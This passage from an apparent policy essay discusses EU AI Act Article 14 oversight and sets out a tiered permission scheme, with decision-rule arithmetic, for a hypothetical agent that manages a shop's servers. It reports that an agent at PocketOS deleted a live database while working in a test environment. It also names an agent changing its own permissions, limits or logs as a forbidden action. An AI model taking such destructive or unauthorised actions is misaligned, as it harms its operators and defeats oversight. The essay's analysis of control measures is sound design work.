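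Article 14 does not define a safe state or set a deadline for the system to reach one. It also requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so its effect will depend largely on how regulators and standards bodies interpret it. The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" once, in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, under emerging technologies that no other code covers.

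A stop button works only if somebody can press it in time, and at PocketOS nobody could have. Even with more time, the overseer may not notice the problem, and humanxai (2026) cites Melanie Fink's analysis of the evidence that limited attention and overreliance on machines weaken human oversight. Requiring a safe state may therefore do more good than requiring a stop button, because a company that has to name the state must first work out what its agent could leave unfinished.

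### An agent that runs a company's servers

Suppose an online shop runs 200 servers and wants an agent to look after them day and night. The shop would probably not have to comply with Article 14, because keeping its own website running is not a high-risk use. An agent that served as a safety component for a power or water supplier might well be covered. The shop can still apply the same thinking, one action at a time:

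| Action | Harm from waiting for a person | Can staff undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and diagnose a fault | Lost orders within minutes | Nothing to undo | Agent alone, with no outside connections |
| Restart a crashed server | Lost orders within minutes | Yes | Agent alone, up to 10 servers an hour |
| Rent extra servers | Lost orders within minutes | Yes, except the cost | Agent alone, up to $500 a day |
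| Install a software patch | Usually little for some hours | Usually | Agent alone on two servers, then a person approves the rest |
| Delete old data | None | Only while a copy exists | A person approves, and the provider keeps a copy for three days |
| Change its own permissions, limits or logs | None | Perhaps not | Never |

The decision rule supports these differences. If a needless restart loses $20 in orders and leaving a crashed server alone loses $300, the agent should restart when the chance of a real crash exceeds about 6%. If keeping useless data costs $150 and losing needed data costs $500,000, the agent should delete only when it is more than 99.97% likely that nobody needs the data. If staff would spot 99% of wrong deletions in time to restore the data from the provider's copy, the average loss from a wrong deletion falls to $5,000 and the threshold to about 97%. Since deletion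 isn't urgent, a person may as well check first.

The agent's general ability is most useful in the first row. It can read thousands of log entries, compare them with past faults and test explanations before an engineer has woken up. The short list of permitted actions limits the harm from acting on a wrong explanation.

At 2 am, a software fault starts crashing servers about a minute after each restart. The agent restarts ten, they crash again, and it reaches its limit. It pages an engineer with its diagnosis. Meanwhile, a fixed program keeps spreading customers across the other 190 servers, so the shop does not depend on the agent. The shop needs only 60 servers at night, so it turns no customers away. During a big sale it might need 195, and would turn away about 3% of its customers until the engineer responded.

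The arrangement is weakest in an emergency that only an unlisted action would solve. Suppose the shop loses $1,000 a minute and the engineer takes half an hour, so waiting costs $30,000. If a badly wrong action would cost $2 million, letting the agent improvise is worthwhile only if the chance of such a mistake is below 1.5%. By the testing rule given earlier, showing that the chance is this low takes about 200 emergencies handled without a serious error.

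At four emergencies a year, a record of that length would take 50 years. The company could build it faster by logging what the agent would have done and by staging emergencies on a copy of its systems. The staged results would be useful only to the extent that the copy resembled the real systems. The company would also have to prevent the agent from reaching the live systems from the copy, since the agent at PocketOS was working in a test environment when it deleted the live database.
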